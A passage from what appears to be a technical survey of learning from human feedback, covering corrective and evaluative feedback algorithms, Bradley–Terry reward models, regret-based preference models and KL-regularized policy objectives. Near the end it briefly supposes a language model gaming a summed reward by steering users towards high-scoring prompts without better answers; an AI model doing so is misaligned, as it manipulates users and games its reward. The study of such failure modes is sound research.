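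CLIC succeeded 93 percent of the time on average, and D-COACH 39 percent, on four simulated robot tasks with a scripted teacher giving directions. Part of that gap comes from CLIC's more flexible policy. A version of CLIC with a simpler policy, closer to D-COACH's, succeeded 65 percent of the time. Comparing that version with D-COACH is a fairer way to measure the effect of interpreting feedback differently.

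### Learning the directions themselves

*CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) avoids stale labels in another way, by training a network to predict the correction from both the state and the action. The label "more" then applies to steering at 0.20 in that state, so it remains true after the policy has moved to 0.50. The ideal correction is the direction in which the action value rises fastest, scaled to length 1, so it doesn't indicate how large the error is.

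To improve an action, the program adds the correction the network predicts, uses the network to predict a correction to the new action, and repeats until the changes become small. The trained network can therefore replace the trainer. During reinforcement learning, it guides every second episode for a limited time, and the agent still learns from the task's own reward.

In a simulated billiards game, 500 to 1,000 corrections reduced the training steps needed by about a third. Scores that only marked shots as good or bad took five times as many labels for the same speed-up. This difference is plausible because a shot counted as good only if it was within 5 degrees of the correct one. If there is one correct direction, a random shot has about 1 chance in 36 of a good mark, while a correction of "clockwise" or "counterclockwise" is informative for nearly any shot. When a four-legged robot had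 to find its way to a goal, scores took almost ten times as many labels as corrections. Demonstrations took fewer than either, at 50 to 100.

Programs supplied the feedback in these comparisons, but the researchers also gave 500 corrections themselves in under 40 minutes and used the resulting policy on a real robot. The method is less suitable for large changes. When they tried to adapt a trained policy to a very different building and allowed corrections of up to 180 degrees, its success rate fell from 68 to 61 percent. A direction is reliable near the action it refers to, and errors accumulate as the policy moves further from that action.

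### A slightly better answer

A person can also show the direction of improvement by returning something better than what they were given. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) describes a search engine that lists results A, B, C and D, and a user who clicks on B and D. The user would apparently have preferred the order B, D, A, C. This order shows the engine how to improve its ranking, but the engine should not treat it as the right answer, because it is probably not the best possible order.

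Their model assumes that an answer y to a query x has a usefulness of U = w*·φ(x,y), where φ lists features of the answer and w* holds the user's unknown priorities. The system keeps an estimate, w, and shows the answer that scores highest under it. When the user returns an improved answer, ȳ, the system applies

w ← w + φ(x,ȳ) − φ(x,y).

The user gives no score, so there is no scale or zero point to misread. If the user returns the answer unchanged, the two feature lists cancel and w does not change.

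The guarantee depends on how helpful the corrections are. Suppose each one closes at least a fraction κ of the gap in usefulness between the answer shown and the best possible answer. This gap is the regret. If no feature list is longer than R, the average regret after T rounds is at most

2R‖w*‖ / (κ√T).

The proof is short:

1. The system showed the answer that it scored highest, so the correction cannot have scored higher under w. The squared length of w therefore grows by at most 4R² per round, and after T rounds w is no longer than 2R√T.
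2. Each update raises w·w* by exactly the usefulness that the correction gained, so w·w* equals the total gain.
3. The product w·w* cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, so the total gain is at most 2R√T‖w*‖.
4. Each gain is at least κ times that round's regret. Dividing by κT gives the bound.

Quadrupling the number of rounds halves the bound. No algorithm can improve on the 1/√T rate in general, and the system does not need κ as an input. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (2021) obtains the same update by taking the derivative of a convex loss, with the same worst-case rate. A direction can therefore come from minimizing a loss, even when the user never supplies a target value.

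Real corrections are sometimes wrong, which adds a term to the bound equal to the average shortfall divided by κ. To see how often corrections are wrong, Shivaswamy and Joachims used data from 16 students who had answered questions with Google. Moving the clicked results to the top improved the ranking for about 60 percent of queries and made it worse for about 10 percent. The clicks remained informative even for students who had unknowingly received the top ten results in reverse order.

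They then simulated users on a large set of search results with human relevance ratings. The update outperformed a standard, periodically retrained ranking method for most of the run, and it took about 30 minutes of computing instead of 20 hours. Because no linear formula fitted the ratings exactly, the regret levelled off above zero, as the extra term in the bound predicts.

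## The case for treating feedback as evidence of what the trainer wants

Shivaswamy and Joachims had to allow for users whose clicks made a ranking worse. Treating feedback as evidence means assuming from the start that trainers make errors like this. The learner compares how probable the feedback would be if the action were right with how probable it would be if the action were wrong, and uses the comparison to update its belief about what the trainer wants.

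### Counting approvals

*Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) introduced an algorithm called Advise that is based on this idea. After an action, the trainer may say "right" or "wrong". The algorithm assumes that the trainer knows which actions are right, but that each label is correct only with probability C, the trainer's consistency. It also assumes that, before any feedback, an action is as likely to be right as wrong.

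Suppose the trainer has called an action right r times and wrong w times. These labels have a probability of C^r (1 − C)^w if the action is right and (1 − C)^r C^w if it is wrong. Bayes' rule divides the first by the sum of the two. Most of the factors cancel, leaving only the difference Δ = r − w:

P(right) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

For a trainer with C = 0.8, the estimate rises as follows:

- Δ = 1 gives 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.80.
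- Δ = 2 gives 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) ≈ 0.94.
- Δ = 3 gives 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.008) ≈ 0.98.

Each approval multiplies the odds that the action is right by C/(1 − C), which is 4 here, and each criticism divides them by 4. As long as C is above 0.5, another approval cannot lower the estimate. The reversal seen with TAMER cannot occur in Advise, because Advise does not compare rewards with a predicted score.

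Ignoring the size of a score also has a drawback. If a trainer politely gives a poor action +0.2, it counts as much as a +1 given with enthusiasm, and three scores of +0.2 would leave the agent 98 percent sure that the poor action is right. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) defend ignoring size because a large score may reflect, for example, the trainer's frustration rather than the worth of the action. They suggest that size could instead indicate certainty, since a trainer is less likely to give a strong score by mistake.

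To turn these estimates into a policy, Griffith and colleagues assume that the trainer has one right action in mind for each state. The policy is a softmax in which each action's preference is Δ × ln(C/(1 − C)), so one approval adds about 1.39 when C is 0.8. This resembles a direction rule whose step size depends on the trainer's reliability. Zhang and colleagues list Advise among the methods that treat feedback as reward. A reviewer of the Advise paper also objected that Δ is really a value, and Griffith and colleagues replied that it measures how likely an action is to be right, not how much reward it will bring.

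Advise works alongside an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that uses the task's reward to estimate how likely each action is to be the best. Advise multiplies these probabilities by the ones it estimates from feedback, then rescales the products to sum to 1. If the probabilities for two actions are 0.3 and 0.7 based on reward, and 0.8 and 0.2 based on feedback, the products are 0.24 and 0.14, and the agent takes the first action 63 percent of the time.

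Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, with a program as the trainer, and compared it with three methods that turn labels into numerical rewards. They scored each method on a scale where 0 is the same learner without feedback and 1 is the maximum possible. When every action received a correct label, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while the best alternative scored 0.58 and 0.16. When half the actions received a label and 80 percent of labels were correct, Advise scored higher than the best alternative in Frogger (0.22 against 0.09) but lower in Pac-Man (0.13 against 0.25). Its lowest score in eight tests was −0.01, while one alternative fell to −2.87.

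People were good enough trainers for the method. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) set C to 0.7 and had 26 volunteers label the moves in recorded Pac-Man games. Agents that used these labels averaged 462 and 413 points on two boards over 1,000 games. Agents with a simulated teacher averaged 444 and 372, and agents with no teacher averaged 426 and 354. The volunteers probably did better than the simulated teacher because it knew only one winning strategy and marked moves from other strategies as wrong.

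Advise keeps a separate count for each action in each state, so nothing it learns carries over to a new state. *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces* (Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz) replaces the counts with a neural network that treats whether an action is right as a hidden variable and the labels as evidence about it. In simulation, this method matched or beat the alternatives on average.

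### Too much confidence in the trainer

The designer has to guess the value of C, and a guess that is too low wastes feedback. When the true value was 0.8 and Griffith and colleagues set C to 0.55, Advise did little better than learning without a trainer. A guess that was too high sped up learning in their two games, but they warn that it can lead to a worse policy, especially when feedback is rare.

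Suppose a trainer's labels are correct 60 percent of the time and the designer sets C to 0.9. Three approvals in a row justify a probability of 0.77, but the formula gives 0.999. With C set to 1, one mistaken "wrong" reduces an action's probability to 0. The agent then never takes that action again, so the trainer has no chance to correct the label.

Even with the right C, the formula can produce overconfident estimates because it treats every label as independent. Cederborg and colleagues note that a trainer who misjudges an action once may be more likely to misjudge it again. If a trainer always repeats the first verdict, three approvals are no better evidence than one, and the estimate should stay at 0.80 instead of rising to 0.98.

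### Learning what silence means

Advise learns nothing from a trainer's silence. Yet in 125 of the 227 training sessions in two studies by Loftin and colleagues, people usually praised correct actions and usually let mistakes pass without comment. Silence from such a trainer suggests that the action was wrong. Their algorithm SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning) uses this information. It assumes that the trainer responds to each action in the following way:

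1. The trainer judges whether the action was correct, and is mistaken with probability ε.
2. If it seemed correct, the trainer stays silent with probability μ₊ and otherwise praises it.
3. If it seemed incorrect, the trainer stays silent with probability μ₋ and otherwise criticizes it.

Silence therefore follows a correct action with probability (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋, and an incorrect one with probability εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋. With ε = 0.05, μ₊ = 0.1 and μ₋ = 0.9, these probabilities are 14 and 86 percent. If an action was equally likely to be right or wrong, one silence lowers its chance of being right to 14 percent. For a trainer who mostly criticizes, with the two μ values swapped, one silence would raise that chance to 86 percent. If μ₊ and μ₋ are equal, silence changes nothing, and praise and criticism have the same weight as in Advise with C = 1 − ε.

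A version named I-SABL infers μ₊ and μ₋ during training. Once praise and criticism have made the correct action clear in some situations, the program can check how often the trainer was silent after correct and incorrect actions there. It starts from a random guess at the target policy, works out which values of μ₊ and μ₋ best fit the record, uses them to improve the guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. In each situation it chooses the action with the highest total of

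k × (praises − criticisms) + m × silences.

The weight k is positive as long as trainers are right more often than wrong. The weight m is positive if silence seems to mean approval and negative if it seems to mean disapproval.

Loftin and colleagues tested both versions online by having people train a virtual dog to chase away rats that appeared at 12 places around the screen. In the first study, 71 people completed at least one session. SABL learned the whole behaviour in 53 percent of sessions, compared with 17 and 19 percent for two learners that averaged scores of +1 and −1. One of these two learners ignored silence, as TAMER does, and the other counted it as 0.

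This comparison tests the evidence reading directly against the target-value reading, but it does not test the use of silence, because SABL assumed here that μ₊ and μ₋ were equal. SABL becomes more certain with repeated approvals, while an average is the same after one approval as after ten, which may explain part of the gap. Unlike SABL, which used only the last key press, the averaging learners also added up repeated presses, so a single +1 could lower the average of an action that had earlier earned +3.

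The second study does test silence. Among 26 people, I-SABL learned the whole behaviour in 50 percent of sessions and SABL in 23 percent. Many participants had experience training dogs, and people with that experience tended to praise without punishing. Most paid participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk both praised and criticized, which would reduce I-SABL's advantage.

Misreading silence can be worse than ignoring it. Loftin and colleagues also used simulated trainers in a grid world with 192 possible target policies, and counted the average number of steps before each learner identified the right one:

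| Simulated trainer | I-SABL | SABL, ignoring silence | SABL, silence means "wrong" | SABL, silence means "right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praises and criticizes | 44 | 47 | 67 | 66 |
| Mostly praises | 69 | 153 | 65 | failed in most runs |
| Mostly criticizes | 76 | 191 | failed in most runs | 51 |

The volunteers who trained Pac-Man were silent about 30 percent of the time. Agents learned faster when the program counted silence as approval, even when the researchers had told trainers that silence meant the move could have been better. These results do not fully support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the agent had to adapt to the trainers' instructions. The recorded moves were better than random, and labelling all of them "good" also worked better than labelling all of them "bad", so the best interpretation of silence may depend on how well the learner is already doing.

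### Approvals that never expire

MacGlashan and colleagues object that Advise and SABL assume that feedback on an action does not depend on the learner's current policy. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Policy Shaping*, the paper in which Griffith and colleagues presented Advise, had already raised the problem. The reviewer gave the example of a rat that learns to pull a chain in stages, much like the dog that learned to touch a circle on a wall.

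Suppose the trainer approves of approaching the chain ten times. If the trainer then stops rewarding it, Advise's estimate does not change. If the trainer instead criticizes it four times, Δ is still 6, and with C = 0.8 the estimate is 0.9998. The odds return to even only after ten criticisms. The formula then counts the criticisms as contradicting the approvals, although each label was correct for the stage the rat had reached.

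Griffith and colleagues replied that feedback only guides the agent's exploration, and that the agent keeps learning from the task's reward after the trainer's shaping ends. That answer is reasonable for Advise, but SABL has no other reward to learn from. The Pac-Man study could not test the objection because its volunteers judged recordings and never saw a learner improve.

### How the trainer produces the score

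The evidence reading does not have to assume that standards stay fixed. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a more general account, in which any feedback is a choice from a set of options. Each option, c, stands for some robot behaviour, ψ(c), and r is the reward function that the person has in mind. The person chooses c with probability

P(c) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′))),

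where the sum runs over all the options c′. At β = 0 the choice is random, and a larger β makes better options more likely. Switching a robot off, for example, is a choice of "stay where you are" over whatever the robot was about to do. The robot uses Bayes' rule to work back from the choice to r.

For reward and punishment, Jeon and colleagues let +1 stand for what the robot did and −1 for what the person expected it to do. The formula then becomes

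P(+1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [r(done) − r(expected)])),

which has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model used to train reward models from comparisons. With β = 1, behaviour worth 5 earns approval 88 percent of the time from a trainer who expected 3. Once the trainer has come to expect 7, the same behaviour earns approval only 12 percent of the time.

The learning rules follow from different assumptions about how the score arises:

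- **Advise.** Suppose a right action always beats the trainer's expectations by a fixed amount, g, and a wrong one falls short by g. The label is then correct with a constant probability, C = 1 / (1 + exp(−βg)), as Advise requires.
- **The direction rule.** Suppose the trainer expects the learner to behave as it usually does. The difference between what it did and what the trainer expected is then the advantage, A. When βA is small, the average of the +1 and −1 scores is about βA/2. This is proportional to the advantage, which is what COACH needs, and the factor β/2 only changes the step size.
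- **The target rule.** Suppose the trainer has a fixed number in mind for each action and reports it with random, normally distributed error. The log-probability of a score f under a prediction H is then −(f − H)²/2σ² plus a constant, where σ is the typical size of the error. A small step that raises this probability moves H towards f, which is the TAMER update.

The last case is not strictly a reward-rational choice, because a number on a scale does not stand for any particular behaviour. It also shows that TAMER's extra weight on recent scores makes sense only if the trainer's number changes over time. Otherwise, a plain average would be the best estimate.

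A more realistic model of the trainer is also harder to use. The robot may never observe the behaviour that the trainer expected, so it has to infer both that behaviour and the reward function. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with the wrong model of a person could infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

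## Ratings, comparisons and what a reward model learns

Developers of a reward model also have to assume something about how people form their judgements. They can ask people to rate each response on its own or to say which of two responses is better, and the two kinds of judgement need different training methods. According to Lambert, developers commonly train on rankings and keep ratings as extra information.

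### Two losses for one pair of answers

Let r(x,y) be the score that the model gives to response y to prompt x. In pointwise regression, people give each response a rating f, and training reduces the squared error:

L = (r(x,y) − f)²

This is TAMER's target rule applied to recorded ratings.

The Bradley–Terry model works with comparisons instead. It gives every item a positive strength, p, and assumes that a judge prefers item i to item j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Writing each strength as e^r and dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the first strength gives

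P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ))) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ),

where σ is the logistic function. Training makes the judges' actual choices as probable as possible. For a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r, the loss is

L = −log σ(r(x,y_c) − r(x,y_r)).

Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 10 to every score for a prompt changes nothing. Judges compare responses to the same prompt, so the amount added can differ between prompts.

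Suppose people rate answer A at 4 and answer B at 3, on a scale from 0 to 4, and choose A when they see the two together. A partly trained model has them in the wrong order, with A at 2 and B at 2.5. Under regression with α = 0.5, each score moves halfway to its rating. Under the Bradley–Terry loss with the same step size, A's score rises and B's falls by 0.5 × (1 − σ(−0.5)), or about 0.31.

| | Regression | Bradley–Terry |
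|---|---|---|
| Loss at the start | 4.25 | 0.97 |
| A's score after one step | 3 | 2.31 |
| B's score after one step | 2.75 | 2.19 |
| Loss if both starting scores were 10 higher | 154.25 | 0.97 |
| Loss once A is at 4 and B is at 3 | 0 | 0.31 |

Both methods correct the order in one step. Regression raises B's score because 2.5 is below its rating, while Bradley–Terry lowers it because B lost the comparison. Losing does not mean B is a bad answer. Lambert points out that the chosen answer may itself be wrong, and that a model can still learn from a comparison between two wrong answers.

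As the last row of the table shows, regression stops when the scores reach 4 and 3, but training on a single comparison keeps pushing the Bradley–Terry scores apart in ever smaller steps, much as repeated praise does under the direction rule. Disagreement between judges stops this. If three judges in four prefer A, the loss is lowest when σ(gap) is 0.75, so the gap is ln 3, or about 1.1. Each comparison therefore pushes the gap in one direction, while the balance of many comparisons sets a target for the gap, though not for either score alone.

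### Turning live scores into comparisons

Comparisons should help most when a person's standards change, because a change that affects two scores equally disappears from their difference. *Pref-GUIDE* tested this on the scores that GUIDE's 50 evaluators had already given in Bowling and the two maze games, Find Treasure and Hide and Seek 1v1. Each score, between −1 and 1, belonged to a short clip of three images and the agent's actions. The researchers found that clips that looked almost identical could have very different scores when they came from different times in a session.

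Their program converts one evaluator's scores into comparisons as follows:

1. It takes a window of ten consecutive clips, which covers about 5 seconds, and assumes that the evaluator's standards did not change during that time.
2. It pairs each clip in the window with every other clip, which makes 45 pairs.
3. If two scores differ by at least 5 percent of the whole feedback range, or 0.1 on this scale, the clip with the higher score wins. If they are closer than that, the program records no preference, with a label of 0.5.
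4. It trains a reward model on the pairs from all the windows, using the Bradley–Terry loss.

A label of 0.5 divides the loss equally between the two possible winners, which draws the two clips' scores together.

Suppose an evaluator gives 0.6 for exploring the maze and 0.2 for standing still early in a session. Later, the evaluator expects more and gives 0.5 for heading to the treasure and −0.3 for exploring. Regression on all four scores predicts 0.15 for exploring, the average of its two scores, which ranks it below standing still. Comparisons between the behaviors scored at the same stage rank exploring above standing still and heading to the treasure above exploring, which is the right order.

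To test the method, the researchers resumed each agent's training from the point where its evaluator had stopped giving feedback. Training continued for 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 minutes in each maze game. Some agents used GUIDE's regression model and others used a model trained on comparisons made from the same scores. The researchers reported separate results for the 15 evaluators with the highest scores on cognitive tests:

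- **Bowling:** With the top 15 evaluators, comparisons led to better performance than regression.
- **Find Treasure:** Comparisons were also better with the top 15 evaluators. With all 50, they did slightly worse than regression.
- **Hide and Seek 1v1:** Comparisons were again better with the top 15 evaluators.

This is good evidence that comparisons help when people score carefully, because both reward models used the same scores. Performance was noticeably worse without the short windows, when the program also compared clips from different parts of the session. This suggests that much of the benefit came from comparing scores given under the same standards. Performance also fell without the no-preference band, when the program treated every small difference as a real preference.

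The researchers attribute the result in Find Treasure to bias and noise from weaker evaluators. Converting scores into pairs may make this noise worse, because each careless score enters many pairs and a difference of 0.11 counts as much as a difference of 1.5.

In a second version of the method, all 50 evaluators' reward models vote on which clip in a pair is better, and the average vote becomes a label between 0 and 1 for training a new model. This version had the best results in every game, and it did about as well with all 50 evaluators as with the top 15. In both maze games it also beat a reward hand-designed by experts. However, voting gives each agent the benefit of 50 people's feedback, and the researchers did not test a similar vote among regression models. These results are therefore weaker evidence about comparisons than those of the first version.

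The researchers used the same window and no-preference band for everyone. They suggest a short warm-up could help fit both to each evaluator.

### Ratings and preferences for the same responses

Pref-GUIDE's evaluators never directly compared two clips. People who see two responses together may notice differences that their separate ratings would miss. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both ratings and preferences for the same responses to compare regression with Bradley–Terry training.

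Annotators saw a prompt and two responses. They rated each response from 0 to 4 on five qualities, including helpfulness, and then said whether one was slightly better, better or much better than the other. They could not choose a tie, but they could reject both responses as invalid. Three to five people usually judged each pair. The researchers averaged the three most similar preferences and discarded pairs on which people disagreed too much, which left 7,118 pairs.

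The preferences mostly followed the ratings, with a correlation of 0.90 between the preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings. But when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 percent of cases, because the five-point scale was too coarse to record those differences.

The researchers also tried two ways of using the strength of a preference, m, which is 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for "much better". With Δ as the gap between the chosen and rejected scores, the losses are:

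- Margin: −log σ(Δ − m)
- Scaled: −m log σ(Δ)

The margin loss uses the strength of the preference as part of a target, because the gap must be wider by m to reach the same loss. The scaled loss uses it as a weight, so a "much better" counts as three ordinary comparisons. Suppose the annotators said "much better" and the model gives the better response a lead of 1. The ordinary loss is 0.31, the scaled loss 0.94 and the margin loss 2.13. If the model puts the better response 3 points behind, the scaled loss is 9.15 and the margin loss 6.00. The scaled loss therefore puts more of its emphasis on pairs the model ranks in the wrong order than the margin loss does.

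Wang and colleagues trained versions of the language model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with each loss and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. The score is the percentage of pairs that a model orders correctly, averaged over four categories.

| Loss | Trained from the language model | Trained from the helpfulness regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | – |
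| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice between regression and comparisons matters little as long as training uses all the information in the annotations. Their results support this, since regression and scaled Bradley–Terry scored only 0.3 points apart on RewardBench. A gap that small is little evidence that either method is better. Retraining the 93.7 model without 42 prompts that partly matched RewardBench prompts lowered its score by 0.4, and the researchers chose which saved version of each model to report partly by its RewardBench score.

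The gain from combining the two methods seems to come from the new judgements rather than the loss. When the researchers turned the old helpfulness ratings into pairs and used those for the second stage, the model scored 92.9, no better than with regression alone. Pref-GUIDE benefited from turning scores into pairs, but Wang and colleagues' annotators rated finished responses, so there was probably less drift for comparisons to remove.

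The order of the stages also matters. Regression after Bradley–Terry training scored 92.2, lower than regression alone. The researchers think this is because Bradley–Terry scores ranged from about −35 to 5, while the regression targets ranged from 0 to 4, so the regression stage began with huge errors.

Those ranges also affect how developers can use the scores. A regression score of 3 means "mostly helpful" for any prompt, so a developer can discard every response below 3. For the best Bradley–Terry model, a response with a score of −15 was about equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair. Developers can still use these scores to choose the best of several responses to the same prompt. Wang and colleagues recommend regression for filtering data and Bradley–Terry models for RLHF, where they consider accuracy more important.

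### Newer datasets and judges

Public datasets of human comparisons are still scarce. Lambert lists HelpSteer2-Preference and its successor, HelpSteer3-Preference, among the largest human preference datasets that developers have recently released. Many new projects use AI feedback or existing reward models instead of collecting their own human data.

Researchers are also still developing the pointwise approach, particularly for language-model judges that write out their reasoning before giving a score. Standard reinforcement learning often rewards such a judge only for an exact match, so if the correct score is 5, a guess of 4 gets the same reward as a guess of 1. *REAL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses squared error instead. It takes the judge's prediction to be the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one, so a judge that gives 60 percent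 to 4 and 40 percent to 5 predicts 4.4.

Their method treats feedback as both a target value and a direction of improvement. The error acts as a negative reward that makes a line of reasoning more or less likely, while regression moves the final number directly towards the correct score. With a 32-billion-parameter model, this raised the correlation with the correct scores by 8.4 points out of 100 over the supervised method it started from. Both methods train on ratings, so this result does not show whether ratings are better than comparisons.

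### Reward or regret

A model that predicts people's choices well may still have learned something other than a reward. This matters most when people compare segments, which are short clips of an agent's behaviour that each contain several actions. Most methods assume that people prefer the segment with the higher partial return, the sum of the rewards within the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people are more likely to judge segments by how good the agent's decisions were.

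They give the example of an agent that loses one point for every step until it reaches a goal. In one segment it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both segments have a partial return of −2, so that model predicts that people would choose each equally often. Most people would presumably prefer the segment in which the agent gets closer to the goal.

The alternative is the regret model. Regret is the amount by which a segment's actions fall short of the best possible behaviour:

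regret = Σ [V\*(s) − Q\*(s,a)] = −Σ A\*(s,a)

The star means the agent acts as well as possible from then on, so A\* is the optimal advantage. The probability of preferring segment 1 is σ(regret₂ − regret₁).

Suppose both segments start five steps from the goal, where the best possible total is −5. After two steps towards the goal, the agent has lost 2 points and will lose 3 more, so its regret is 0. After two steps away, it has lost 2 points and will lose at least 7 more, so its best possible total is −9 and its regret is 4. The model now predicts that people will choose the better segment 98 percent of the time.

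The optimal advantage compares an action with the best possible one, so, unlike the advantage COACH uses, it stays the same throughout training and a fixed reward model can represent it.

Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited preferences based on regret are enough to recover a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. Preferences based on partial return are not always enough. For example, adding 2 to every reward in the walking task changes no comparison between segments of equal length, but each step now gives a reward of +1 instead of -1, so the agent does best by never reaching the goal.

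They also collected preferences from people in a grid world, a simple game played on a map of squares. The regret model predicted these preferences better than partial return did and led to better policies. However, the evidence comes from a game in which the result of each action is certain. The model also assumes that people can recognize good decisions, which is less likely in a field they do not know well.

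Chance makes the question harder. Someone who wins the lottery has a high partial return but probably still made a bad decision by buying the ticket. The regret model predicts that people will judge the decision, but Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on their training and how researchers ask.

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tested whether researchers can influence which preference model people's choices follow. Showing people each segment's partial return or regret brought their choices close to the corresponding model. Training people to use one of the models also worked, although in a follow-up the training did not carry over to a new task. Changing only the wording of the question had a weaker effect and did not work in every setting. How researchers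 collect preferences therefore affects what a reward model learns.

### Why an advantage can serve as a reward

If people's preferences follow regret but a developer assumes they follow partial return, the training program still fits a number to each action, adds up the numbers in each segment and compares the totals. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) points out that the number it learns is then an estimate of A\*, which the developer mistakes for a reward.

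This sounds serious, because an advantage already includes an action's future consequences and reinforcement learning adds up the future again. But if the program learns A\* exactly, the mistake does not change which policies are best:

1. In every state, the best action has an optimal advantage of 0 and every other action has a negative one.
2. An agent that receives A\* as its reward can therefore never collect a total above 0.
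3. It can always collect exactly 0 by taking the best action each time, so the best possible future total is 0 in every state.
4. The new value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted future total, or A\*(s,a) + γ × 0 = A\*(s,a).
5. The actions with the highest new value are the ones that were best under the true reward.

In the walking task, a step towards the goal now earns 0 and a step away earns −2. These rewards show immediately which step is better, so the agent doesn't need to learn it from the number of steps left. In simulations, a standard learning algorithm learned faster from an estimate of A\* than from the true reward. Reinforcement learning is not necessary here, since the agent can simply take the action with the highest advantage.

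The proof requires the highest advantage in each state to be exactly 0, and a learned estimate may not meet that condition. Comparisons leave an added constant undetermined, and errors can create loops worth more than finishing the task. In 90 small grid worlds, Knox and colleagues shifted their estimates so that the highest advantage in every state was 0. Using the shifted estimates as a reward then worked as well as directly choosing the action with the highest advantage.

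### What this implies for language models

Knox and colleagues apply the same idea to the training of ChatGPT and other assistants. Developers train a reward model on comparisons between single responses and then optimize each response for its own score, as if the conversation ended there. This amounts to setting the discount factor γ to 0. If the score is an ordinary reward, that is hard to justify in a multi-turn conversation, because a response can affect later turns.

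If the score is an optimal advantage, the same procedure makes sense. Suppose a user makes a vague request and an annotator prefers a clarifying question to a guess. The question may not be useful in itself, but it leads to a better conversation. If the annotator's preference accounts for this, choosing the highest-scoring response is right whatever the discount factor. Developers could keep the same code but would interpret the score differently.

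This is a more consistent explanation of why the method works, but the method's success does not show that annotators judge by regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that training on single responses largely removes the differences between the preference models. One reason is that the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two responses' scores. The optimal advantage is A\*(x,y) = Q\*(x,y) − V\*(x), and V\*(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels out. We therefore cannot tell from the comparisons whether a score is an action value or an advantage.

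That does not matter when a developer only wants the best response to each prompt. It does matter if the developer adds up scores over a conversation, because each response affects which prompts come next and therefore which unknown constants enter the total. A model could then raise its total by steering the user towards prompts that happen to have high scores, even if its answers were no better.

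## Matching a target policy or following a gradient in language models

The score for a language model's response can come from a reward model or from an automatic check of whether an answer is correct. A model that pursues the score alone may stop writing fluent, varied text. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, the starting model for this stage of training. For each prompt x, they look for the policy π that maximizes

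E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average reward of the model's responses. The second uses the KL divergence, which is the average of the log-ratio log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over those responses. A larger β increases the penalty for departing from the reference policy.

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) divides training methods into two families by how they pursue this objective. Policy-fitting methods start from a formula for the best policy and train the model to match it, which is a form of the target-value reading. Policy-improvement methods sample responses from the current model and make each one more or less likely, which fits the direction reading.

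### The policy that solves the objective

The formula for the best policy takes four steps to derive:

1. Multiply each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), then divide by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. This gives π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), where the total, Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β), is the partition function.
2. Take logarithms and rearrange: r(x,y) = β log(π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).
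3. Put this expression for r into the objective, which becomes β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π\*).
4. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is 0 only when the two policies are the same. The best policy is therefore π\*, and the best possible value of the objective is β log Z(x).

The second step also gives the target that fitting methods use:

β log(π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) = r(x,y) − β log Z(x).

The right-hand side is a reward minus the best achievable value for that prompt, where the value includes the penalty, so it is an optimal advantage.

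Suppose a model answers a question correctly 20 percent of the time, the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β is 0.5. Then Z = 0.2 × e² + 0.8 ≈ 2.28 and β log Z ≈ 0.41. The target is 0.59 for a right answer and −0.41 for a wrong one. A model that reaches both targets answers correctly 65 percent of the time. Going from there to 100 percent would increase the penalty by more than it would increase the reward.

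Z is easy to compute when there are only two outcomes, but for a language model it is a sum over every possible response, which is why many methods avoid computing it.

### Stepping along the gradient

Policy-improvement methods don't need Z. They apply the direction rule to responses the current model has just written, weighting each by its reward minus a baseline, r(x,y) − b. A language model chooses one token, or piece of text, at a time. In *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, He, Xia and colleagues (2025) prove that the baseline can change from token to token and still cancel out on average, provided it does not depend on the token the model is about to choose.

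Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, describe how three common methods choose b:

- PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward. The critic is typically as large as the language model.
- GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward.
- RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) also samples a group, but for each response it averages the rewards of the others. REINFORCE is the basic policy-gradient method.

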